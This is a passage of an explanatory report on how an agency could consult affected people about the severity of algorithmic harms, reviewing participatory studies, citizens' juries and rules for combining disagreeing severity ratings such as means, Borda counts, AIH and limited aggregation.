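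**Recruitment.** Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Harassment*, surveyed disabled people about harassment in social virtual reality (VR), where people wearing headsets meet as avatars. The researchers asked non-profit organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind and the Amputee Coalition, to advertise the survey on their mailing lists and social media. They then screened volunteers with a questionnaire about their disability and their experience of harassment. An organisation's support makes a study more credible, but its mailing list misses people who are not on it. The agency could also write to claimants directly, and it should offer more than one way to reply. Participants in the 2023 workshop described older Black adults who missed information about COVID-19 vaccinations because it was only online, and a deaf woman who could get news of her place on a transplant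 list only by phone.

Li and colleagues paid each participant $10 for a survey that took 50 minutes on average, or about $12 an hour. If a benefits agency paid claimants to take part, the fee could count as income and reduce their next benefit payment. The agency would have to settle whether it does before inviting anyone.

To protect participants from distress, the VR survey let them skip questions or withdraw, according to its ethics section, although the description of the survey calls all questions mandatory. The researchers also reviewed the wording for sensitivity and collected no identifying information. They would still have reported suspected abuse of a child or dependent adult, as state law requires. Claimants face a similar risk of having their answers reported if they mention, say, undeclared earnings while describing how they coped with a late payment. The agency should tell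 them beforehand what it would do with such information, or have an outside body collect the answers and pass on only the results.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI. On the first day, they agreed on rules about listening, speaking time and confidentiality. A later exercise showed them how some people find it easier to be heard than others. In a session about severity, people should also write down their own ratings before any discussion, so that a confident speaker doesn't set the level for everyone. Caseworkers should probably not attend, because Venkatasubramanian and colleagues warn that marginalised people can't take part fully alongside those responsible for their situation.

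**Reporting back.** Many community members at the 2023 workshop said researchers kept asking for their input without paying them, then ignored it and never followed up. The agency can at least send participants a draft summary to correct, and later tell them which reform it chose and why. The Swiss assembly went further by letting participants watch on a large screen as staff edited the wording of their proposals.

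### A survey of people who were harmed

The VR survey shows what people can say about the severity of harms they have experienced. Other users caused these harms, not an AI system, but the method would work for either. The 67 participants described 152 incidents of harassment, most of which fell into eight types taken from earlier studies. A few did not fit, such as three cases in which harassers deliberately triggered symptoms. One man had told other users that he had an extreme fear of people picking their noses, and they picked theirs and laughed.

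For each incident, participants said whether it had caused any of four broad kinds of harm and could add others. They described each harm, rated its severity from "not severe at all" to "very severe" and explained the rating. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 19 types of harm in five categories: emotional harm, deeper and longer-lasting psychological harm, social harm, the return of symptoms or trauma, and physical sensations. The table shows ten of these types, with ratings converted to a scale from 1 to 5.

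| Type of harm | People | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one's disability afterwards | 4 | 4.25 |
| Phantom sensations | 3 | 4.00 |
| Avoiding social VR | 13 | 3.92 |
| New or reawakened trauma | 34 | 3.65 |
| Trouble sleeping | 16 | 3.56 |
| Thoughts of self-harm | 2 | 3.50 |
| Loss of self-worth | 33 | 3.45 |
| Sadness | 37 | 3.27 |
| Anger | 29 | 3.21 |
| Humiliation | 13 | 2.92 |

People who had hidden their disability after an incident rated that harm highest. One woman removed the sign of her disability from her avatar to stop others mocking her. Phantom sensations, which people feel without being touched, came next. A participant with low vision felt as if somebody had plucked out her eyes while others laughed about them.

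Participants' reasons for their ratings are at least as useful as the ratings themselves. People who gave high ratings wrote that the harm was hard to get over or affected their ability to socialise, and some had turned to a therapist. Those who gave low ratings wrote that the effect was brief or that they could cope alone. Humiliation ranked last partly because several people said it had not affected their daily routine. Participants were thus judging how long a harm lasted and how much it affected the rest of their lives, which is close to gravity and remediability. The agency could add these criteria to its own scale.

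The ranking is much less reliable. The top score comes from only four people, one of whom must have given a 5 and the others a 4. Twelve of the 19 means lie between 3.42 and 3.65, so their order could easily change with a few more participants. People rated only harms they had experienced, so different people rated different harms and may have used the scale differently. The researchers also sorted the harms into types after people had rated them, so a single rating may have counted towards several types.

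Li and colleagues call thoughts of self-harm the most severe harm in the psychological category, but the two people who reported them gave ratings of 3 and 4, a lower average than for trouble sleeping. This complicates the view that only those who experience a harm can characterise it. The researchers may be right, since such thoughts can precede a death. But one of these participants described the thoughts as occasional, so the category's name may sound worse than what this person went through. Two ratings are too few to settle how severe the harm is, and an assessor who saw only the average would not know that the researchers had judged it differently.

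All participants lived in the United States, and the researchers note that people with mental health conditions and mobility-related disabilities dominated the sample. More than half were aged 25 to 34. Everyone had disclosed their disability in social VR and was still an active user, so the survey missed people who had always hidden their disability and people who had left permanently because of harassment. "Avoiding social VR" might have scored higher if those who had left had taken part. Similarly, a survey of current claimants would miss people who have stopped claiming.

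### A community audit workshop

In a workshop, people can build on one another's ideas, which helps them find harms that a questionnaire would miss. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute session that the organisation Queer in AI held at a European AI conference in 2025. Sixteen queer attendees formed four groups, and each group examined one kind of system:

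- a mental health chatbot offered to queer young people
- a free chatbot that shows advertisements based on what users confide in it
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- a labelling operation in which low-paid workers read hateful content to train such filters

The groups had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet. They classified harms with the 4Cs, a scheme that Sonia Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova developed for online risks to children. "Content" covers what a system produces, promotes or removes, such as a chatbot reply that treats being gay as an illness. "Conduct" covers behaviour the system makes possible, such as using intimate confessions to target advertising. "Contact" covers the connections it creates or cuts, such as a friend recommendation that outs somebody. "Contract" covers the terms people have to accept, such as a privacy policy they can't understand.

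For each harm, the groups also noted where in the system's development it could arise. All four traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group that examined the image filter asked who had decided what "sexually explicit" means, and argued that the filter could cost drag performers and transgender creators their income. Participants also saw that, across the four systems, the people most exposed to harm had the least power to challenge the terms.

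Pranav and colleagues suggest that participants reached their conclusion about early design choices through lived experience rather than technical analysis. This is hard to accept, because the participants had technical backgrounds in AI and the worksheet asked them "Who decided this problem needs solving?" The researchers say that the shared worksheet may explain why the groups agreed. They had no conventional audit of the same systems for comparison, so they can't show that the workshop found anything an ordinary auditor would have missed.

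Nobody rated or ranked severity. On the worksheet, groups were asked for their "top 2-3 findings", which could mean the most severe, the most common or the easiest to explain in a short presentation. The mental health group made the one observation that bears on severity. It listed several dangers of the chatbot, but added that the benefit of access might outweigh them for queer people who can't safely see a therapist. How bad a system is for somebody depends partly on what they would have without it, and an outsider can easily forget to ask about that.

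The agency could extend such a worksheet by asking groups to give each harm a severity level and say how hard it would be to undo. Half an hour would probably be too short to both collect and rate harms. Two sessions would be better, with someone removing duplicates and writing clear descriptions in between.

### Scenario writing by laypeople

Judging a harm is harder when the system that might cause it does not exist yet. Scenario writing helps people imagine the harm by writing a short story set in the future. According to *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news by Kieslich and colleagues, these stories should be plausible but are not meant as predictions, and they are especially suitable for identifying new issues.

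For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich and colleagues asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse. The writers then explained why these effects mattered and how the effects related to their own values. The researchers mapped the effects and found that people with different social backgrounds and attitudes to AI anticipated different ones.

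The writers' explanations help in judging severity because they show what people think a harm would damage. The number of stories about a harm is not a measure of how serious it is. If 30 people wrote about loneliness and two about suicide, this would show that loneliness comes to mind more easily, not that it is worse. The writers were also imagining the future, so their stories can't replace accounts from people who have been harmed.

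In the questionnaire for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some participants say what could go wrong in a given scenario and how likely that is. They then suppose that it has happened and describe a possible consequence. This separates likelihood from consequence, and an agency could adapt the questionnaire to collect severity ratings by asking for a severity level right after the consequence.

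In other projects, language models write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) uses a prompt for a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, in which generative AI in the news does harm. Under the prompt's instructions, the characters must not reflect on what happened, so that readers have to judge for themselves. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), the model rewrites a story as if a new law were in force, for example one that requires publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles.

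Comparing a person's ratings of the two versions would show how much of the harm they expected the law to remove. The agency could test its reforms the same way, with one story about a wrongful repayment demand and another in which a second reviewer checks the file first. But the stories would contain only what the model came up with. Claimants should therefore write the first versions, or at least correct them, because the main reason for asking laypeople is that they may think of something new.

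### Citizens' juries and assemblies

A citizens' jury is a panel of residents, chosen partly by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and agree on recommendations. Larger panels are often called assemblies. Both resemble the agency's decision-making more than the other formats do, because members have to set priorities and defend them to one another.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, report on a jury in Brussels that considered a hypothetical AI system for rationing electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough for every household. In *A citizen jury for socially acceptable AI systems*, FARI's interview about the project, Pop Stefanija recalls that the Dutch prime minister had to resign and warns that a system built only for efficiency can end up totally unfair.

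The organisers advertised online and on the street, attracted about 100 candidates, and selected 20 by a lottery that took their characteristics into account. The jurors were paid and met for three eight-hour weekend sessions. A computer scientist and a legal scholar spoke as experts. Jurors wrote their own short stories about life with the system, then listed households and values and ranked both by priority. In one exercise, they had to choose which of two randomly selected fictional households should get electricity first.

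Deciding which households to put first in a brownout is a way of judging severity, though the jury did not call it that. Everyone faces the same loss, so one reason to put a household first is that the loss would hurt it most. The discussion became emotional, and jurors appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity. They ended with seven principles for the system. For example, it must guarantee everyone's primary needs, redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people and not cut anyone off without checking their situation.

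Under the principle about primary needs, the benefits agency would prioritise preventing demands that make families lose their homes over saving a larger number of people an overdraft fee. The principle gives less guidance when a late payment leaves a household without food. Pop Stefanija and Heyman were somewhat disappointed that the list looked much like the abstract principles experts usually write. A priority list also mixes severity with fairness, as answers to trade-off questions do, so the agency would need to record the jurors' reasons as well as their ranking.

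The Swiss assembly, whose 40 members met in November 2025, narrowed a longer list of issues to five. Working groups discussed what they expected and feared from AI, and a vote on the second day left eight clusters of issues. On the third day, the groups argued over which mattered most, merged some clusters and dropped one as a separate topic. The final five were the role of the state, access and education, work, ways to tell human creations from AI output (including a label for human work), and responsible practices.

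These are policy areas rather than harms, and the assembly did not rate how serious anything was. The result was similar in June 2023, when 1,000 Americans proposed and ranked statements about what making AI safe for the public should involve. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* concludes that they were more concerned about good governance than about specific risks. An agency that wants to know which harm people think is worst therefore has to ask about harms explicitly, or people are likely to discuss solutions instead.

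Splitting a panel by topic allows more depth, but it also makes the topics harder to compare. The National Youth Council of Ireland's *NYCI AI Youth Juries Report* (2026) presents the work of 48 young people in six juries, each of which examined one major issue, such as AI chatbots and companions. A jury that considers only chatbots can't judge whether they are a more serious problem than the issues the other juries discussed.

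A panel of the general public may also overlook harms that fall on few people. Before the Swiss assembly, 734 residents answered a survey about six possible problems with AI. Malicious use worried 81% of them, and biased or unfair decisions worried 50%, the lowest share. None of the assembly's five issues was about biased decisions. Most assembly members said their households had enough money, and very few were unemployed, so hardly any would have had much contact with a benefits agency's fraud checks.

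The agency could deal with this by inviting people who had faced a wrongful demand to testify to the jury. The Brussels jury heard only from academics. Pop Stefanija and Heyman say that logistics and their own assumptions about what counts as expertise kept out members of energy-sharing initiatives, who could in principle have spoken. Witnesses could tell jurors how bad each harm was, and the jurors could decide how to weigh the ruin of 50 families against 5,000 late payments.

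### Objections to consultation

**Consultation takes work from people who can least afford to do it unpaid.** One participant in the 2023 workshop had spent many unpaid hours reviewing an academic paper about sex workers and explaining the harm it could do. The paper appeared without any of the suggested changes. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that paying people for this work creates another problem, because someone who needs the money to feed their family is not really free to refuse.

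This would apply to many of the agency's claimants. Not paying them would hardly be fairer, since only people with time and money to spare could then take part. The agency can reduce the pressure by paying people for their time even if they don't finish, which would make them freer to withdraw. In the VR survey, people received their $10 after they had completed it and the researchers had validated their responses, so someone who stopped because the questions upset them may have got nothing.

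**Consultation can make people relive what happened.** Participants in the VR survey had to describe each incident and each harm separately, and they reported more than two incidents on average. For 31 of the 67, the harm included recurring thoughts or memories of the harassment, and answering meant going through the harassment again in writing. Nobody was there to notice if they became distressed. Li and colleagues chose a survey over interviews to identify as many types of harm as possible.

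Not asking also has a drawback, because others will then rate the harm without hearing from anyone who has experienced it. The agency can often get what it needs with fewer painful questions. To judge severity, it has to know what a wrongful demand did to a family and how long the effects lasted, but it seldom needs to know how the caseworker spoke to them. It can use existing testimony if the people who gave it agree. It can also ask people about a described case instead of their own, as the Queer in AI workshop did by having groups examine types of system. The agency would learn whether its precautions had worked by making a short call a day or two later.

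Many people invited to a consultation don't take part, and those who do can be unrepresentative. In Brussels, only 14 of the 20 selected jurors came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the last. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered the survey and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. Compared with the other respondents, these volunteers were more likely to have a university-level education and less likely to be on the political right. Such differences add to the philosophical objection that spokespeople may not resemble those they speak for.

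Organisers can correct some of this. Among all Swiss respondents, 44.0% had a university-level education, compared with 49.2% of the volunteers, but a weighted lottery brought the share down to 37.5% in the assembly. But a lottery can balance only the characteristics that organisers have recorded, and it can't select people who never replied. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports on an EU project aimed at getting assemblies to take account of intersectionality, the way disadvantages such as poverty and disability combine.

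To judge how severe each harm is, the agency should first make sure it hears from several people who have experienced it, and then look for variety among them in savings, family situation and health. Even a perfect cross-section of claimants would not be enough, because a randomly chosen panel would almost certainly include nobody who had faced a wrongful demand. People chosen for their experience of a harm can't show how common it is, but the agency can estimate that from its files.

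**Consultation often comes too late.** Pranav and colleagues argue that developers make the most consequential decisions at the beginning, when they define the problem and collect data, but that organisations typically consult affected communities only after a system is in use. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, an article about a study of welfare claimants by Dong and colleagues, similarly argues for involving people in developing AI systems. In the article, Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, warns that ignoring vulnerable groups could lead to unjustified benefit withdrawals or false accusations.

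Although the Brussels jury met before anything had been built, the organisers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". A consultation that starts early can still leave out the option that some participants would prefer.

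Meeting early also had a disadvantage. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could tell them, and they had no experience of such a system. People consulted early can still change the design, but they have to imagine the harm. By the time people have experienced the harm, the design may be fixed.

This problem affects severity judgements less than design advice, because many harms are not specific to one system. Losing a home over a wrongful debt is much the same whether a caseworker or a program made the mistake. Before buying new software, the agency can therefore ask people who have been through such a loss to rate how serious it was, and use their ratings to decide which mistakes the software must avoid. It should ask again after the first few months of use, since the new system may cause a harm that nobody had experienced before.

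## Combining judgements that disagree

Once the agency has its ratings, it has to choose a rule for combining them. Several rules seem fair, but they can rank the same harms differently.

### One set of answers, three rankings

Suppose 1,000 people rate from 1 to 5 how serious each of the agency's three harms would be for them and their household. Of these, 900 have never been flagged as possible fraudsters and 100 have. The ratings are invented, and for simplicity everyone in a group gives the same answers.

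| Group | Wrongful demand | Late payment | Fraud label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people never flagged | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 flagged people | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The agency could take the mean of all 1,000 ratings, which gives the fraud label a score of (900 × 2 + 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 2.3. It could average the ratings within each group and give the two groups equal weight, which gives (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5. Or it could score each harm using the average from the group that rates it highest, which gives 5.

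| Rule | Wrongful demand | Late payment | Fraud label | Place of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | Last |
| Equal weight for each group | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Second |
| Highest group rating | 4 | 3 | 5 | First |

The label comes last, second or first, and nobody has changed an answer.

Averages with other weights fall between these results. If *w* is the flagged group's share of the total weight, the label scores 2 + 3*w*, the late payment scores 3 − *w* and the demand always scores 4. The label overtakes the late payment when *w* exceeds 1/4, and the demand when it exceeds 2/3. In this sample, each flagged person would have to count more than 3 times as much as each unflagged person to move the label out of last place, and more than 18 times as much to put it first.

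Some rules move smoothly from the mean towards the maximum. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm in language models, combines its judges' scores with one called log-sum-exp. A common form is:

score = (1/β) × ln(mean of exp(β × rating))

The result is close to the ordinary mean when β is near 0 and approaches the highest rating as β grows. With β = 1, the fraud label scores 3.07 and moves just ahead of the late payment at 2.93. With β = 3, the fraud label scores 4.23 and also overtakes the demand. This rule gives a few alarmed raters more weight without letting them decide the result alone, but whoever sets β can change the ranking.

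One part of the order is safe. Both groups rate the demand above the late payment, so any rule that respects unanimous opinion will do the same. If the agency can fund one reform and goes by these ratings alone, it can rule out faster checks and concentrate on whether a second reviewer for repayment demands matters more than a clean-up of old fraud markers. (The number of people each harm hits could still bring the late payments back in.)

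### Why averaging levels is unsafe

The mean depends on the numbers that stand for the levels, and on an ordinal scale those numbers are largely a matter of habit. Suppose two people rate two harms on a four-level scale. Both call harm A "high", while one calls harm B "low" and the other "very high". With the levels numbered 1 to 4, A wins:

A: (3 + 3) / 2 = 3

B: (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5

If the top level is numbered 8 instead of 4, B wins:

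A: (3 + 3) / 2 = 3

B: (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5

The scale only ranks the levels, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 8 fit it as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) makes the same point about ratings of computer-generated text, where the system people like less can get the higher mean rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes such numbering decisions as "somewhat arbitrary and made mostly for convenience".

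Some averages can still be useful, because most people may treat the levels as roughly equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this with a question about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. After answering, people in the United Kingdom and the United States moved sliders to show how far apart they had taken the eleven answers to be. The researchers measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, which gives 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks was 0.174, so the gaps were uneven, but not extremely so.

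Kaiser and Lepinteur then looked at how often relabelling could overturn published findings on wellbeing. About 60% of the results from leading economics journals could change sign if the answers could be given any numbers that kept their order, and about 25% could if the numbers also had to be plausible. Comparisons of effect size were less robust than signs. Estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment, for example, varied widely.

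The agency can run a similar check on its own ranking. With equal weight for each group, the demand leads the label by 4.0 to 3.5, but that lead disappears if the top level counts as 6 instead of 5. That change makes the gaps between levels 1, 1, 1 and 2, an unevenness of 0.2, which is only slightly more than the average person showed in the slider task. So the agency shouldn't rely on that lead. If it uses the mean of all ratings instead, the label overtakes the demand only when the top level counts for more than 22, and it is hard to believe that anyone would space the levels so unevenly.

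Ordinal regression is a statistical alternative that estimates how likely people are to choose each level, without assuming that the levels are equally spaced. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends it for research on how people use computers, where averaging single survey items is common. Ordinal regression would help the agency compare the two groups more reliably, but it wouldn't give the agency a reason to weight either group more heavily.

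### Medians and rankings

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are lined up in order. It can be found without giving the levels numbers, so relabelling the top level can't change which level is in the middle. In the example, the medians are 4 for the demand, 3 for the late payment and 2 for the label.

These are the majority's ratings. The label's median would still be 2 even if 499 of the 1,000 people rated it 5, so the median is a poor choice for anyone worried about small groups. It is also coarse. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) calls it "relatively blunt" for scales with few levels, and an agency that rated 20 harms on five levels would get many ties.

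Rank-based rules ignore the levels and use only each person's order. The best known is the Borda count. With three harms, a person's worst harm gets 3 points, the next 2 and the mildest 1:

Wrongful demand: 900 × 3 + 100 × 2 = 2,900

Late payment: 900 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 1,900

Fraud label: 900 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 1,200

The label is last again. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart a person thinks two harms are. The flagged people rate the label three levels above the late payment, but they would give it the same points if they rated it only slightly higher.

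A stranger flaw of the Borda count is that two options can swap places even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates this with 15 people who rank four options, where option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One person prefers x to z but ranks y first. If she instead submits a list with x at the top and z at the bottom, x beats z by 52 to 51, and she gets a result she likes better by misreporting her views. Claimants who badly want the agency to clean up its fraud markers could try the same thing by ranking wrongful demands last.

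The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet five conditions at once. The rule must accept any combination of rankings, always produce a complete and consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, order any two options based only on how people rank those two, and prevent any one person from always getting their way. The Borda count fails the fourth condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some critics reply that it is unreasonable to demand all five. Another response is to use information that rankings don't contain, by comparing how badly off different people are.

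### Comparing one person's "4" with another's

Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, distinguish two such comparisons. Comparing levels means judging, for example, that a flagged person with a fraud label is worse off than an unflagged person facing a wrongful demand. Comparing units means judging the size of differences, for example that the step from 2 to 5 for one person is three times as large as the step from 3 to 4 for another.

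The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a rule based only on the worst-off person needs comparisons of welfare levels between people, while adding up their welfare needs comparisons of units. The same holds for severity ratings. To use the highest group rating, the agency has to believe that a flagged person's 5 is worse than anyone else's 4. To use a mean, it has to believe that one person's extra point is as large as another's, because a mean lets one cancel out the other. The highest group rating therefore requires less from the scale, and relabelling the levels doesn't change how it ranks harms.

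Even comparisons of levels are open to doubt, because people use scales differently and some are rating a harm they have only imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that comparing people's welfare is harder to justify if welfare is a feeling only the person can observe than if it consists of resources or what people are able to do.

This gives the agency another reason to define its levels by consequences, such as having to borrow for a month. But a scale based only on observable consequences would leave out most of what is wrong with a fraud label. The agency could add consequences of shame that people can report, such as avoiding other offices or hiding the matter from relatives, though these would still cover only part of the harm.

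### How AI Harmonics ranks harms

*AI Harmonics*, by Vei and colleagues, tries to rank harms without assigning numbers to their severity. Its test data came from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. In March and April 2024, invited experts read descriptions of the incidents and made 816 annotations recording who was harmed and how. The analysis sorts the annotations into nine categories of harm and nine groups of stakeholders.

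Severity comes in through the groups. The user of the method puts them in order, from the group whose harm matters least to the group whose harm matters most. For the test, Vei and colleagues used this order:

1. artists and content creators
2. subjects
3. business
4. investors
5. workers
6. users
7. vulnerable groups
8. government and the public sector
9. the general public

For each category of harm, they work out what share of the annotations concerns each group. They then draw a curve, adapted from the one behind the Gini index of income inequality. Going through the groups in order, the horizontal axis adds up their shares and the vertical axis rises by 1/9 per group. The score, called AIH, is the area under the curve. For category *i* with *M* groups and shares *f*:

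AIH_i = ∫₀¹ ℓ_i(x) dx, where ℓ_i joins the points (f_i1 + … + f_ik, k/M) for k = 0 to M

The area has a simple meaning. It depends only on the average place in the order of the groups that a category harms:

AIH = (average place − 0.5) / M

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, equivalent to an average place of about 8.2 out of 9, between the government and the general public. Physical and psychological harms followed, both at 0.73, though the paper's summary doesn't mention psychological harms alongside physical ones. Financial and business harms came last, at 0.51.

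Vei and colleagues checked their score against the Criticality Index, which comes from research on cyberattacks. Facchinetti, Giudici and Osmetti, in *How to measure cybersecurity risk*, applied it to a telecommunications company's records of problems reported by customers in seven industries. Each problem had a severity of high, medium or low. With *K* levels, where level 1 is the most severe and *p_k* is the share of problems at level *k*, the index is:

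I = [(K − 1)p_1 + (K − 2)p_2 + … + p_(K−1)] / (K − 1)

Customers in defence reported 34 high, 149 medium and 7 low problems:

(2 × 34 + 149) / (2 × 190) ≈ 0.571

Facchinetti and colleagues advised the company to deal with defence first because it had the highest score, although the confidence intervals of all seven industries overlap.

AIH and the Criticality Index are the same measure on slightly different scales, as Vei and colleagues show. Agreement between them therefore confirms that the calculation is right, but it isn't independent evidence for the ranking. Both average the places in an order, so the step from first to second place counts as much as the step from eighth to ninth. Replacing arbitrary scores with places removes one source of disagreement but keeps that assumption. Applied to the ratings from the agency's 1,000 people, the Criticality Index would give 0.75 for the demand,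 0.475 for the late payment and 0.325 for the label, which are the mean ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the AIH score measures

The results depend mostly on the order of the groups. Vei and colleagues say that their order is "for illustrative purposes only" and that users can replace it with their own, based on expertise or consultation. But their main finding relies on it, because political harms mostly fall on the general public and the government, the two groups at the top.

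The order is also hard to defend. "Subjects" are people such as patients, students and immigrants whom a system targets and who have little or no control over it. A benefit claimant with a secret fraud score fits this definition well, yet harm to subjects counts for less than harm to businesses and investors. A harm that fell only on subjects would score 0.17, compared with 0.39 for one that fell only on investors.

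Vei and colleagues tested how robust the results are. When they randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, the categories at the top and bottom stayed the same. When they swapped adjacent groups in the order up to five times, the rankings of the harms hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. These checks suggest that a few missing incidents or minor disagreements about the order wouldn't matter much. They don't test a real dispute about whose harm matters most, because moving the general public from the top to the bottom takes eight such swaps.

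The third check comes closer, because the researchers looked for the orders that would give each category its lowest and highest scores. Political harms could score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, so the illustrative order put them almost as high as any order could. Reversing that order would change every score to 1 minus its old value, which would put political harms last with 0.15 and financial harms first with 0.49.

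Vei and colleagues describe AIH as a measure of how concentrated harm is, but it doesn't measure concentration in the ordinary sense. A harm that falls entirely on one group is as concentrated as a harm can be, yet its score depends on where that group comes in the order: 0.06 for artists, 0.5 for workers, who are in the middle, and 0.94 for the general public. A harm split equally between artists and the general public also scores 0.5.

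The score also does not measure severity as most people understand it, because the experts who annotated the incidents recorded who was harmed but not how badly. A misleading political advert seen by the general public therefore counts for more than the death of a worker. The original Criticality Index is better in this respect because it starts from a severity level for each event. The paper presents the method as giving a voice to the people AI failures affect most, but in this test experts annotated the incidents and the researchers chose the order of the groups. An agency that likes the method could ask claimants to rate every incident and use those ratings instead of that order.

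### Counting everyone equally

Pooling, which gives every rating the same weight, is easy to explain, and nobody has to decide who belongs to which group. It also loses little when groups mostly agree. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The raters' traits, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained only about 2% of the variance in the ratings, and combinations of traits about 7%. Features of the requests, such as danger to children, explained 27%. (The researchers had chosen requests that ranged from harmless to terrible, so most of the variation was bound to come from the requests.)

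Pooling works badly in the agency's case because the disagreement is about a single harm that few people know. The sample contains more of these people than a random one would. About 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 claimants carry a fraud label, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and the label's mean would fall from 2.3 to 2.03. With pooling, whoever recruits the sample sets each group's weight, probably without meaning to.

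The same problem can arise in a language model that rates harms. Developers often train models on the judgements of many human annotators, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs that common ways of combining these judgements can violate basic conditions for fair aggregation. An agency that uses such a model as a rater therefore adopts the developer's way of combining judgements.

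### Weighting by exposure

Equal weights make sense when people have about the same at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that this is why citizens have equal votes in general elections, and that power should otherwise be in proportion to people's stakes. At the agency, this principle would give flagged claimants more weight in judging the fraud label. The 900 others may be right that a label would hardly trouble them, but the software doesn't assign labels at random, and the people it flags may be those who depend on several offices and would be seriously affected if any of them became suspicious.

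On this principle, feeling strongly about an issue doesn't give anyone extra power. That is sensible, because otherwise people could gain influence by exaggerating, but the agency then needs another way to measure what people have at stake. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that stakes can be uncertain, hard to compare or strategically reported, and that a measure in money can miss dignity and irreversible harm. Even those who agree that votes should be weighted disagree about how. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend a different one.

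Measuring stakes is also partly circular, like choosing whom to consult, because a person's stake is largely how serious the harm would be for them. The agency can instead use facts from its files, such as whether someone has been flagged or how much of their income comes from benefits. These facts show who is exposed, but not whether a flagged person's judgement should count as much as those of 3 other people or 18.

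The weights should also differ between harms, because people who were flagged know about the label and people who have waited for money know about late payments. Each harm's score then reflects a different mix of people's views, so the ranking depends even more on comparing one person's "4" with another's.

### Letting the worst-affected group decide

A stronger version gives the decision to the group that suffers most. If the flagged people decide, the label comes first. This rule protects a small group from being outvoted by people who have little to lose. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare, although Rawls was writing about basic goods, not ratings.

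Choosing the worst-affected group is circular in the same way. In the example, the flagged people seem the obvious choice, but the sample may not include anyone who lost a home after a wrongful demand.

Taking the highest group rating for each harm avoids choosing one group, but splitting people into smaller groups then tends to raise the ratings. Each new group is another chance for some harm to reach 5. Small groups' averages also vary more by chance, and the rule picks the highest ones. With 30 groups, most harms might be rated at the top of the scale, leaving the agency without a ranking.

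Both rules also ignore how many people a harm affects. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst-off and adding everything up. Voorhoeve (2014) writes in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that many people would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm, but that many would also let one person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden. His rule fits both judgements. *On Limited Aggregation* describes the rule as giving a person a stronger claim to help the more they would gain and the worse off they are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and the decision-maker chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum of claims that count.

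Under this rule, the agency wouldn't weigh all 5,000 late payments a year against the 50 wrongful demands. An overdraft fee of €200 is probably too small to count against the loss of a home. But if 300 of the delays each left a household without food, those claims might count, and together they could outweigh the 50. To apply the rule, the agency therefore needs to find out how many delays are that bad.

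Under this approach, somebody still has to decide how strong is strong enough. It may also give odd results when groups are combined. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* responds to an objection by Joe Horton, who argues that on some views of this kind, two groups that each lose a contest could win when combined, even against the two winners combined. An agency that compared its reforms office by office could then reach a different decision from one that compared them all at once.

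### Deliberating towards agreement

The agency could bring people together to discuss their ratings, instead of combining them, and hope that the differences shrink. This works best when discussion can remove the cause of the disagreement. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate ambiguity, where individual raters are unsure because they lack information, from disagreement, where they are sure but differ. Raters get more context for ambiguous cases, while a group discusses the disputed ones and writes guidelines for later raters.

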